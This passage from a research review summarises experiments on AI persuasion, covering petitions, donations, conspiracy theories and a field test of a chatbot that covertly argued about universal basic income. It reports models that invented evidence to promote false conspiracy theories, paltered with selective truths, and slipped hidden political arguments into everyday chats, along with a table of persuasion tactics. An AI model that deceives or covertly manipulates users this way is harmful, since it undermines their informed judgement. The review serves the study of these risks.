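Models do not follow word limits reliably, so the researchers corrected the target every day. The new target was (*E* − *pM*) ÷ (1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the data already collected, *M* is the model's average length so far and *E* is the average length they wanted. For example, if a model had averaged 61 words by the halfway point and the researchers wanted a final average of 51, the new target would be 41.

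When models had to write at a human pace and length, they were about as persuasive as the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 percentage points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Models without these limits were 4.2 points more persuasive than the limited ones, so their lead over the debaters appears to come from how much they can write in the time available.

The experiment's website blocked copying and pasting, so that nobody could paste in text written by a model, and prevented human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. They therefore had to compose every message on the spot. Real campaigners with a good library of prepared answers could paste them in within seconds, and might do better.

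### What the claim counts can explain

The unlimited models made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the limited ones about 12. Across the groups of humans and models, those that made more claims were more persuasive. The number of claims, measured on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion between groups. On that scale, going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. After accounting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and models.

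Listeners' ratings of their conversation partners support the same conclusion. Limiting the models lowered ratings of argument strength and of how much listeners had learned by about 12 points each. Ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment fell by only 6 or 7 points, and listeners found the limited models more human-like.

These results support the information account from the earlier British experiments. They are also stronger evidence that volume matters, because this time the researchers changed it directly. But the limit changed the length of messages, the speed of replies and the number of claims at once. A long message may persuade because it looks thorough, whatever it contains, and a listener who waits a minute and a half for each reply may lose interest. Researchers could separate these explanations by testing long messages with few claims, or long messages that arrive slowly.

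The number of claims alone does not easily explain why the coached debaters and the limited models tied in persuasiveness. The debaters' 54% increase amounted to about 1.6 extra claims, which implies they made roughly three per conversation before coaching and fewer than five afterwards. The limited models made about 12. The debaters may have chosen better claims or used them more skilfully, or they may have persuaded in ways that a count of claims does not measure.

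The quiz experiment suggests that tone may be another factor. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and human persuaders wrote 14, but length no longer clearly explained Claude's lead when Liu and colleagues analysed several features of the text together. The only feature that did was Claude's more frequent use of words such as "absolutely" and "completely". The analysis was exploratory and counted words without considering their context, so these words may only accompany some other feature of Claude's writing.

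### Inaccurate claims went unnoticed

Hackenburg and colleagues found that listeners could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. If listeners discounted bad information, a persuader who relies on volume would gain less. The researchers used an automated system to extract each claim and check it against the web. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. How well informed people are after such a conversation therefore depends heavily on which model they talk to.

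In the quiz, by contrast, people did become more sceptical after catching Claude promoting a false answer, probably because false claims were easier to spot there. A quiz taker who already knows the answer can recognise a false one immediately, but few people know enough about pensions or welfare benefits to notice which claims are wrong when they hear 37 in 14 minutes.

### Text, strangers and paid listeners

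The models' main advantage may be specific to text. People can skim a 294-word message quickly, but they cannot listen much faster than someone can comfortably speak, so a model that talks would lose much of its lead in word count. Human persuaders might also benefit from tone of voice, rapport and physical presence. Hackenburg and colleagues caution against expecting too much from this, since earlier research found that political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text. Another study found that adding attentive, non-judgemental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive.

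All the human persuaders were strangers to their listeners. In everyday life, people often take advice from a friend, doctor or colleague they have trusted for years, and these experiments do not show whether a model could be as persuasive as such a person.

The listeners were also paid to stay in the conversation. Simon argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that when one American campaign sent voters chatbot text messages, only 1.7% replied.

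Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, accepts that the models won these contests but puts their overall persuasive ability between that of a typical person and a typical professional. This estimate is based mainly on how little effect AI persuasion seems to have had in the world so far. It also covers a much broader set of skills, including building relationships and influencing mass audiences, so it is compatible with the models having a clear lead in typed one-to-one conversations.

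### Raising money for Save the Children

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. The researchers worked with the fundraising firm AppcoUK, whose team had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Listeners talked to either one of 18 AppcoUK canvassers or Claude Opus 4.6, the most persuasive model in the earlier experiments. A control group had a non-political conversation instead. Afterwards, each listener received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity.

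The researchers told Claude to explain concretely what a donation would achieve, a strategy that had worked in their earlier research on prompting people to act. In the latest version of the paper, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus (about 21 pence) compared with the control group, while the canvassers raised it by 6.6 points. The figures in the first version were 17.2 and 6.4 points, so Claude's effect was roughly three times as large as the canvassers' in both versions. Claude increased both the share of people who donated and the average amount that donors gave.

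This result matters because information-heavy conversations can change opinions without getting people to act. The experiment also gave the canvassers a cause they knew well, although they still had to type. But the most a listener could give was a £1 bonus from the study itself, and Linch argues that the paper substantially overstates the result because decisions about fractions of a pound may reveal little about ordinary donations. AppcoUK's past donors had given an average of about £36.50 each, presumably out of their own money.

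The experiment also gives little evidence of why Claude did better. Listeners rated their partner on 14 items covering seven ways of encouraging a donation, such as helping them plan how they would give or making them feel they would regret not giving. Claude scored higher than the canvassers on all 14, even though the researchers told it to use only one of the seven strategies. It may have used them all anyway, but listeners who liked the conversation may also have given it high marks for everything. They did rate Claude as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to.

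### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the listeners to a follow-up survey. The median gap since the conversation was ten months for the first two experiments and about five months for the other two. The models' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effects had also shrunk substantially.

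In the earlier British experiments, more than a third of the effect remained after one month. The two results are consistent with an effect that keeps fading, although they come from different models and issues. The researchers had not planned the follow-up, and the result may depend on who chose to return, so the figure is less certain than the immediate effects.

A few months later, people from the fundraising experiment received a new £1 bonus and could again donate some of it to Save the Children. The original conversation with Claude no longer had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

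Because the effect fades, a political campaign's conversation with a voter the day before a vote could have several times the effect of one held the previous winter. Many people already talk to chatbots repeatedly, and a campaign or company could also hold repeated conversations with the same person. These experiments did not test whether that would keep the effect from fading or make it grow.

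## Petitions and donations: when a conversation changes what people do

People often agree with a cause without acting on it, so an organisation that wants signatures or money needs to know whether a persuasive conversation changes what people do as well as what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg and colleagues measured attitudes and actions after the same conversations. They ran two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, and collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults.

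### Counting signatures

The researchers used ten real British petitions, eight in each experiment. The petitions included the Woodland Trust's to protect trees, the Electoral Reform Society's for a more proportional voting system, and Save the Children's on child poverty. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI talked to participants for about seven minutes on average. The researchers told the models to get the person to sign without revealing this aim. The control group chatted with a model about a neutral subject.

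Only people who completed the form on the petition website counted as having signed. The researchers did not store the names and email addresses, and some people may have typed false ones, but signing still took more effort than ticking a box in a survey.

The first experiment measured three other acts. Participants received a bonus of between 50p and £4 and could donate any part of it to the organisation behind the petition. They could click on the screen up to 100 times to earn the organisation 3p per click. They could also redirect the money they had raised to GiveWell, which evaluates charities. In the second experiment, participants chose whether 25p of the researchers' money went to the organisation, to GiveWell or to neither.

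| Act | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8 pp | +19.7 pp |
| Choosing the organisation over an alternative | +11.3 pp | +6.1 pp |
| Share of the bonus donated | +4.9 pp (about 8p) | not measured |
| Clicks to raise money | +2.3 clicks | not measured |

The effects on signing are large. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed earlier randomised experiments on petitions and found that their own effects were comparable to, and often larger than, those of face-to-face canvassing and messaging campaigns, although the earlier studies varied widely.

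The evidence on effort is much weaker. An extra 2.3 clicks earned an organisation about 7p, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the child poverty petition. The effect on donations was clearer but also small, perhaps because the models were arguing for signatures rather than donations. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues told a model to raise money for Save the Children, it increased donations by about 21p out of a £1 bonus.

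The researchers changed several things between the two experiments, including the models, two of the petitions and most of the prompts. One prompt used in both experiments raised signing by 12 percentage points in the first and 16 in the second, so the new prompts cannot fully explain the larger effect in the second experiment.

### Changing minds and getting signatures

The first experiment had 15 persuasive conditions, pairing each of five models with three types of prompt. One type asked for facts about the issue, another asked for facts about the organisation, and the third was drawn at random from a pool of 200. For each condition, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how much the conversation increased support for the petition and how much it increased signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Across the eight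 strategies in the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18.

An invented pair of prompts shows what this means in practice:

| Prompt | Shift in support (0–100 scale) | Extra signatures per 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| A: explain why old woods matter | +10 | 12 |
| B: help the person plan how to sign | +3 | 20 |

A researcher who measured only attitudes would recommend prompt A, and a charity that followed this advice would get eight fewer signatures per 100 conversations than with the other prompt. Both prompts in the example still increase both outcomes. If the true correlation is near zero, pairs like this are about as common as pairs in which one prompt does better on both measures. The correlation is across prompts and models, not people, so a person's opinion may still affect whether they sign.

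The first experiment had fifteen conditions and the second had eight, which is too few to estimate a correlation precisely. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.5 to 0.5 for the first experiment and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so a fairly strong positive relationship is still possible. Error in each condition's estimated effect also tends to push the correlation towards zero.

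Participants' ratings of how much they had learned, collected after the conversation, are further evidence of a gap between attitudes and acts. Conditions with higher ratings had larger effects on attitudes, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments, but the correlations with signing were −0.15 and −0.16. There were few conditions, but enough to show a strong relationship with attitudes.

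The prompt that asked for facts about the issue gives more direct evidence, because the researchers assigned it at random. In the first experiment, it raised support by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for the randomly drawn prompts, but it raised signing by 12 pp, compared with 13 pp for the others. The information account, in which models persuade by supplying many relevant claims, may therefore explain why people change their opinions but not why they act.

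Akbulut and colleagues also found that changes in attitude did not always come with changes in behaviour when they compared Gemini 3 Pro with one-sided information cards. In conversations about public policy, the model changed more opinions and made people more willing to sign a petition, but it did not significantly increase donations to a campaign group. In conversations about investment, more people staked part of a bonus on the strategy they had chosen, but they were not significantly more likely to ask for a financial adviser. Conversations about food supplements changed some preferences but had no significant effect on either action the researchers measured.

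In *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026) had GPT-4o discuss Latin American immigrants with 658 white Americans. Some conversations presented immigrants only as fellow Americans, and some presented them as fellow Americans who also had a distinct Latin American identity. These conversations made participants less inclined to see immigrants as a separate group and more willing to help them, but had no significant direct effect on behaviour.

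### Eight strategies for getting people to act

Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies in their second experiment, with about 1,000 participants for each. The example sentences below are invented and refer to a petition to protect trees.

| Strategy | What the model tries to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy or outrage | "Picture the wood you played in as a child, felled in an afternoon." |
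| Implementation intentions | Agree a plan of when, where and how to sign | "When the petition page opens after this chat, enter your name and email straight away." |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | "You're clearly someone who stands up for what you care about." |
| Commitment escalation | Obtain a series of increasingly specific commitments | "You agree that old trees need protecting, so would you put your name to that?" |
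| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine regretting inaction | "If this wood is gone next year, will you wish you had signed?" |
| Issue information | Give facts and evidence about the issue | "An ancient wood takes centuries to form, so new saplings can't replace it." |
| Impact information | Show what one person's action can achieve | "A council dropped a similar plan after 5,000 residents signed." |
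| Combined | Choose freely among the other seven | "You told me you love this wood, so when the page opens, add your name." |

The combined strategy raised signing by 23.7 pp, followed by implementation intentions at 21.2 pp and commitment escalation at 20.6 pp. Issue information came last at 16.2 pp, although it was among the best strategies for changing attitudes. (The paper's abstract says that all eight strategies beat the best one for attitudes, but that strategy was one of the eight, so only seven could have.)

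The strongest and weakest strategies differed by 7.5 percentage points, or 75 signatures per 1,000 conversations, which would matter to a campaign. But even the weakest strategy produced about 160 extra signatures per 1,000 conversations, so having the conversation at all mattered more than choosing the best strategy. The combined strategy's lead of 2.5 percentage points over implementation intentions could be due to chance.

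Implementation intentions may also be more effective than this experiment could show. Psychologists developed them for people who mean to do something and then forget or put it off. Participants in this experiment could sign the petition within minutes, so they had little time to forget. A plan might help more with an appointment the following week.

Research on conversations between humans also suggests that the choice of strategy explains little about who acts. *Persuasion for Good* (2019) is an early study of online dialogues in which one person asked another to donate to Save the Children. It sorted the appeals into ten types, including foot-in-the-door, which resembles commitment escalation because the persuader makes a small request before a larger one.

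*How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (Petrova, Sokol and State, 2026) later used three models to label all 1,017 dialogues with a more detailed list of 41 strategies. Knowing which broad categories a persuader had used barely helped to predict who donated. Guilt was an exception. When persuaders tried to induce it, for example by mentioning starving children and asking "Don't you want to help stop that?", 33% of people donated, compared with 56% in the other dialogues. Guilt may have put people off, but persuaders may also have resorted to it when people were already refusing.

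### Converting opponents and mobilising supporters

Suppose one person rates the tree petition 2 out of 7 before the conversation and another rates it 6. The model might move the first person to 4, a large change of attitude, but she still doesn't support the petition and is unlikely to sign. The second person's rating can rise by only one point, yet he may sign as soon as someone asks him. Changing a person's mind is called conversion, and getting someone to act on what they already believe is called mobilisation.

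Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effects on attitudes came mainly from people who did not already support the petition, while the effects on actions came mainly from people who did. Supporters had little room to move up the attitude scale, but the researchers checked this and concluded that it did not explain the pattern. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so the finding needs confirming. It would help explain the lack of correlation between the two effects, because a prompt that changes the minds of non-supporters and one that gets supporters to act affect different people.

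The distinction matters when designing a nudge, because reminders and simpler forms mostly help people do what they already favour. A worker who thinks pensions are a waste of money needs reasons to change her mind, while a colleague who has meant to enrol since the spring needs the form and a time to fill it in. A designer should therefore find out which of these people are common in the target group before writing messages. A test that measures only attitudes could lead the designer to reject a nudge that works, because the opinions of people who already agree will hardly change.

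### A chatbot's personality and its advice

*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the way a chatbot comes across affects how much people give to charity. The study involved 360 people in the UK and the European Union who had donated to charity before. Each spent three minutes with one of eight versions of GPT-4o, which asked for money for an invented wildlife charity. The versions differed in attitude (optimistic or pessimistic), tone (authoritative or submissive) and type of argument (emotional or rational). Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to give.

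Donations did not differ significantly between the eight personalities (p = 0.07). People gave slightly more when the chatbot was pessimistic than when it was optimistic, but the difference was marginally significant (p = 0.05) and accounted for about 1% of the variation in donations. They also trusted the pessimistic chatbots less, thought they were less competent and felt worse after talking to them. Genç and colleagues suggest that people may have donated to relieve their bad mood, but did not test this.

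Across all eight versions, people who trusted their chatbot more also gave more, by about €1 for each point on the trust scale. Yet optimistic chatbots were trusted more but, if anything, raised less money, so choosing a chatbot because people trust it may not increase donations.

The experiment has several weaknesses besides the virtual money. It had no group without a persuasive chatbot, so it cannot show whether any version increased donations. With about 45 people per version, it could also have missed small differences. In a separate check, only about a quarter of people recognised the submissive tone when the chatbot was also optimistic, so some of the personalities did not come across as intended.

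An adviser can also make a good impression without influencing the decision. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. Some first discussed the split with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another person, and others decided alone.

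People rated ChatGPT about 0.9 standard deviations more trustworthy and 0.9 more convincing than the human advisers. Yet the average donation was £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. None of these differences was statistically significant.

Unlike the models in the petition experiments, ChatGPT had no instruction to persuade. It approved of the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, close to the human advisers' £35.90. But when Maier and colleagues put the decision to ChatGPT directly, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. A model's choice when asked in isolation is therefore a poor guide to how it will advise someone.

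### Cheap acts, paid attention and a single occasion

Signing a petition is free and has no drawback beyond some unwanted email, and the donations came from bonuses that participants had just received. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to more demanding behaviour, such as getting vaccinated.

A campaign would also have to find people willing to talk to the model. One American campaign's chatbot messages got replies from 1.7% of recipients. At that rate, contacting 10,000 people would lead to 170 conversations. If each conversation raised the chance of signing by 19.7 percentage points, the campaign would gain about 33 extra signatures. The true number could be higher, because people who reply may already be sympathetic and therefore easier to mobilise, or lower, because they would not be paid to finish the conversation.

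Hackenburg and colleagues recorded each act only once. That is enough for a petition, which people sign once, but saving energy depends on repeating small acts for months. A household's meter can record this repeated behaviour.

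## Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The experiments described so far used petitions, policies and candidates that all have well-informed supporters and opponents, so they could not show whether a model persuades better when it is right. Conspiracy theories, which hold that a group has secretly coordinated to bring something about, are better for testing this because most popular ones are false. Belief in them is also reputed to survive any amount of contrary evidence. One influential explanation is that the belief meets a psychological need that facts do not satisfy.

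### The debunking study of 2024

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (*Science*, 2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested the simpler explanation that believers rarely hear evidence that answers their own reasons. Someone who thinks NASA staged the Moon landing, because the flag appears to wave, will learn little from a general history of the Apollo programme.

Participants described a theory they believed, explained in writing what convinced them and rated their belief from 0 to 100. The researchers' software inserted the theory and the rating into the prompt for GPT-4 Turbo and sent the written explanation as the first message of the conversation. The model's first reply could therefore address the participant's own evidence, such as the waving flag in Moon landing footage. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*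 (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) reprints the prompt, which instructed the model to persuade the person "based on their own reasoning" and in simple language. The conversation ran for three rounds, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic with the model.

Belief in the theory fell by about 20% in relative terms, so a person who started at 80 would typically have ended near 64. Belief also fell among people with deeply entrenched views, and the conversation weakened belief in other conspiracy theories it had not covered. In the first of the two experiments, the researchers contacted participants again after ten days and after two months, and the effect was still present at two months. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

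In 2026 *Science* attached to the article an expression of concern, a warning that journals issue while they examine a problem. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the published analysis did not apply the screening rules as described, and that a coding error had added spliced rows to the public data. The researchers reported these problems to the journal themselves and said that their reanalysis found effects in the same direction and of similar size. Their corrected data, released in September 2026, include 2,044 believers in the main analyses and still show a fall in belief of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said in Retraction Watch's report *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments, which is more reassuring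 than a reanalysis of the same data.

The approach also seems to work on theories that have only just appeared. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 789 Americans in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. Five turns of conversation with a model reduced belief in the conspiracy theories circulating about the assassination attempt.

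### Does a true conclusion have an advantage?

A model that argues only against false theories might persuade people because it is right or because it argues well. Three hypotheses make different predictions about what happens when a model also argues for a false theory.

True conclusions might win out by themselves because they have more and better evidence behind them. Stafford (2025) takes roughly this view in *Language models are persuasive*. He accepts that a model may persuade people of falsehoods for a while, but expects whoever makes the case that best fits the facts to have the advantage. If so, a model allowed to lie should still be better at debunking a false theory than at promoting it.

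Truth might instead have an advantage only when the model is required to be accurate. Promoting and debunking conspiracy theories should then be about equally effective when the model may lie, and debunking should be more effective when it must be accurate. If truth has no advantage at all, the two should be about equally effective in both conditions.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested these predictions in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100, which left room for the rating to rise or fall. A model then argued for or against the theory, with the side chosen at random. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

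The first three experiments used GPT-4o. The first used a version that researchers had trained further to remove nearly all its safeguards, and the second used the standard model. In both, the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence. The third used the standard model with instructions to make only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when promoting | Change in belief when debunking | False claims when promoting |
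|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% |

In the first two experiments, the difference between the effects of promoting and debunking conspiracy theories was small enough to be due to chance. That counts against the idea that truth is inherently more persuasive, at least on average. These figures compare ratings before and after the conversation, without a control group, but in earlier experiments of this kind, ratings barely changed among people who chatted about something else.

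Debunking produced large changes in belief more often than promotion did, which the averages don't show. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people in the debunking group moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% in the promotion group. Promotion tended to persuade many people that a theory might have some truth to it, while debunking led a smaller number to give theirs up almost completely.

### Trust in a model that misleads

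Stafford also expects people to learn not to trust models that lie, and so to stop listening to them. In the first experiment, trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after promotion and 0.37 after debunking. Participants also rated the promoting model as more collaborative than the debunking model, its arguments as stronger and its information as newer to them. Costello and colleagues suggest this may be because participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so the debunking model had to disagree with them.

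Participants appeared to trust the model more when it promoted conspiracy theories than when it debunked them, but this result is less certain than the effect on belief. With standard GPT-4o, the difference in trust was no longer statistically significant. When the researchers pooled all four experiments and included only conversations in which the model followed its instructions, trust and ratings were slightly higher after debunking. The paper does not reconcile this with its other results. Participants gave these ratings before learning that the model might have lied. The ratings therefore show that undetected lies reduced trust little or not at all, which fits earlier evidence that listeners cannot tell a model's false claims from its true ones. The experiments did not test what happens to trust once people find out about the lies.

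After giving their ratings, everyone in the promotion group learned that the AI might have used false information. They then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which received the full transcript and rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. One participant in the second experiment began at 49 on the theory that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour, rose to 99 after the promoting conversation and ended at 10.

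This is encouraging, but the conditions were close to ideal. The correction came within minutes, opened with an admission and drew on a complete record of what the first model had written. Someone misled at home by a propagandist's chatbot would probably get none of this.

### Telling the model to be accurate

The accuracy instruction reduced the effect of promoting conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and left debunking roughly as effective as before. This is what we would expect if truth has an advantage when something constrains the model, and it counts against the hypothesis that truth never has one.

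The instruction reduced the effect of promotion in two ways. In 14.8% of the promotion conversations, the model did not try to persuade the person that the theory was true. In setting out the facts, it often argued against the theory, and belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. In the other 85.2%, it argued for the theory but raised belief by only roughly 7.6 points, about 64% of the standard model's effect. Combining the two gives 0.852 × 7.6 − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.3 points, close to the observed 4.6. So of the 7 points or so that promotion lost, about 4 came from weaker arguments and 3 from conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory. Costello and colleagues attribute the loss largely to those conversations, which seems to understate how much less persuasive the case for a false theory is when it has to be accurate.

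The comparison with the standard model is limited because the researchers recruited the two groups separately and did not preregister the third experiment. Within that experiment, they randomly assigned participants to promotion or debunking, so separate recruitment does not affect the gap between those two groups.

Promotion still increased belief under the accuracy instruction. A model can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive ones and leaving out the context, a practice called paltering. When arguing for chemtrails, for example, it could truthfully mention that governments have seeded clouds to make rain. In the quarter of the standard model's promotion conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 11.5 points. A fact-checker who examined each claim separately would find little wrong with such a conversation.

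### When a model refuses to mislead

An instruction in the prompt can't stop someone who wants to deceive people, because that person writes the prompt. Only safeguards that a developer builds into the model can help, and those in GPT-4o did very little. The standard model tried to promote the conspiracy theory in 97% of conversations, the same share as the version without safeguards.

The fourth experiment assigned each of 1,272 people one of four leading models of early 2026. The models were again allowed to invent evidence. The table shows the results when each model was prompted to promote the theory.

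| Model | Tried to promote it | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and declined in another 15.6%, so most of the people the researchers had assigned to be misled ended up believing the theory less. The other three models were about as willing to promote a theory as GPT-4o had been. A developer can evidently build a capable model that resists such instructions, but three of the four companies had not. The first experiment also shows that this protection is limited, because anyone able to retrain a model may be able to remove its safeguards.

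Claude made false claims about half as often as Grok and Gemini, yet it increased belief at least as much. Three models are too few to prove much, but the result agrees with the earlier British finding that there is a trade-off between persuasion and accuracy, though not because false claims persuade better.

### What people would post

The clearest sign that truth has an advantage on its own came from a different measure, the social media posts that participants in the fourth experiment wrote about their theory before and after the conversation. Participants rated how likely they would be to share each post, and five models then scored whether it supported or opposed the theory.

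After debunking, the share of people who would probably share a supportive post fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against the theory rose by 22.2. Promotion had much less effect. It raised the share who would post in support by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and about 4 with Gemini, and none of these increases was statistically significant. Where the models did as instructed, debunking shifted posts about three times as much as promotion did. (Across all conversations the ratio was 28 to 1, but that figure mostly reflects GPT-5.2's refusals.)

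Promotion and debunking had moved belief by similar amounts, so differences in belief do not explain this gap. The gap also appeared among people whose belief had not moved towards the model's side. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. A person may therefore find a theory more likely but still not want to spread it.

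Participants reported whether they intended to share but published nothing, because the researchers thought it unethical to prompt real posts in favour of conspiracy theories. They cite earlier research in which stated intentions to share were a reasonable guide to real sharing. The petition experiments show why it is still worth counting actions separately from intentions.

### The objection to before-and-after ratings

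Wardle and colleagues argue that this line of research is based on too narrow an idea of persuasion. Each conversation with a chatbot is different, depending on what the person writes and on processes inside the model that researchers neither control nor see. Yet most of the studies are randomised trials that compare ratings before and after a single session, as if everyone had received the same message. The trials also tend to ignore what people think they are talking to.

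Wardle and colleagues draw their evidence from transcripts of the 2024 study. Some participants dismissed the chatbot as naive ("You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows"), and others became angry. These people would be rated as unpersuaded, but Wardle and colleagues suggest that the argument may have hardened their beliefs or put them off chatbots generally. The model also affirmed people's views and reflected them back, as counsellors do in motivational interviewing, although it was not prompted to do so. This makes it harder to attribute changes in belief to the facts alone.

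Defenders can answer the charge that the research captures only short-term change by pointing to the two-month follow-up. It covered only one of the two experiments and relied on another survey rating, but two months is a long time for the effect of a three-round conversation to last. The 2026 study has no equivalent follow-up. Its researchers had to correct every misled participant, and did so within minutes, so the study cannot show how long belief in a false theory would have lasted.

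The variety of the conversations is a less serious problem for the trials than Wardle and colleagues imply. Psychotherapy trials also compare treatments that differ from patient to patient, and random assignment still lets researchers measure the average effect. To learn which part of the treatment worked, they have to vary the parts. In *Just the facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand did so with eight versions of the debunking conversation and 1,297 people, and the effect persisted through most of the changes. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that debunking did not depend on people knowing that they were talking to an AI. But across the four experiments of 2026, people who already trusted AI changed their beliefs more, whichever side the model took.

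The most relevant evidence on whether arguing with a model hardens people's beliefs comes from Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*. They had a model fact-check the claims of 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 presidential election, and belief fell most among the strongest believers. This makes widespread hardening unlikely, although the strongest believers also had the most room to fall, and an average can hide a minority whose belief rose. To find any such minority, researchers would need to follow up with the people who left angry, as Wardle and colleagues recommend. Many of those people would probably have closed the chat after the first reply if they hadn't been in a paid experiment.

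## Field tests of covert persuasion: an everyday chatbot and a Reddit forum

Unlike paid study participants, most people who open a chatbot want to plan a trip or get help with work, not read an argument about policy. A company that wanted to influence its users' politics would have to work its arguments into these conversations. xAI's chatbot Grok did so clumsily in May 2025, when it began adding claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa to replies about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues tested what a subtler attempt could achieve.

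### A chatbot with a hidden instruction

The researchers built a chatbot platform with web search, voice and file uploads, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Fewer than one in a thousand enrolled, and those who did were more Democratic and more politically engaged than voters in general. For four weeks, the researchers simply got participants used to the platform by paying them to complete weekly tasks on it, such as planning a trip. They also asked those who already used another chatbot to bring over a summary of their preferences. Average trust in the platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

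In August 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups:

| Group | People | Chatbot for eight weeks | Chat in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert | 1,422 | With a hidden instruction to persuade | Neutral topic |
| Overt | 632 | Unmodified | One openly persuasive conversation |
| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified | Neutral topic |

Velez and colleagues chose universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions, as the topic because opinions about it should have been easy to change. Few Americans have firm views on UBI, politicians rarely discuss it, and it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs or money. AI companies might also have a reason to promote it, since some people in the industry see it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

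In the covert group, the chatbot argued against whatever view of UBI the participant held at the start. It was instructed to mention UBI only when a conversation already touched on subjects such as taxes, poverty or automation, and then in just one or two sentences, at most once per conversation. A second model checked each mention and removed it if it came in a closing paragraph and seemed forced.

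### How often the argument arrived

Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the topic, but after five weeks only a third had. The researchers then added an economics story to the platform's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money and the economy on its home page. They did this for all three groups, so the comparison stayed fair. By the end, 60% of the covert group had had at least one conversation in which the chatbot mentioned UBI. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks.

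Even the lower figure may be too high, because the researchers paid participants $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations. Some mentions also contained no argument. By the researchers' classification, the chatbot argued its assigned side at least once with only 44% of the covert group, and people averaged 1.2 such conversations in eight weeks. Arguments against UBI were harder to fit in naturally, and the chatbot often acknowledged the policy's benefits before expressing doubts.

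Other political topics would have given the chatbot even fewer opportunities. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. Politics seems to be similarly rare on commercial services. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, even though the midterm elections were only weeks away.

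### Weak delivery or weak arguments

After eight weeks, the covert instruction had shifted attitudes by about a tenth as much as one overt conversation:

| Measure | Covert instruction, eight weeks | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Steps on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote | 1 pp | 21 pp |

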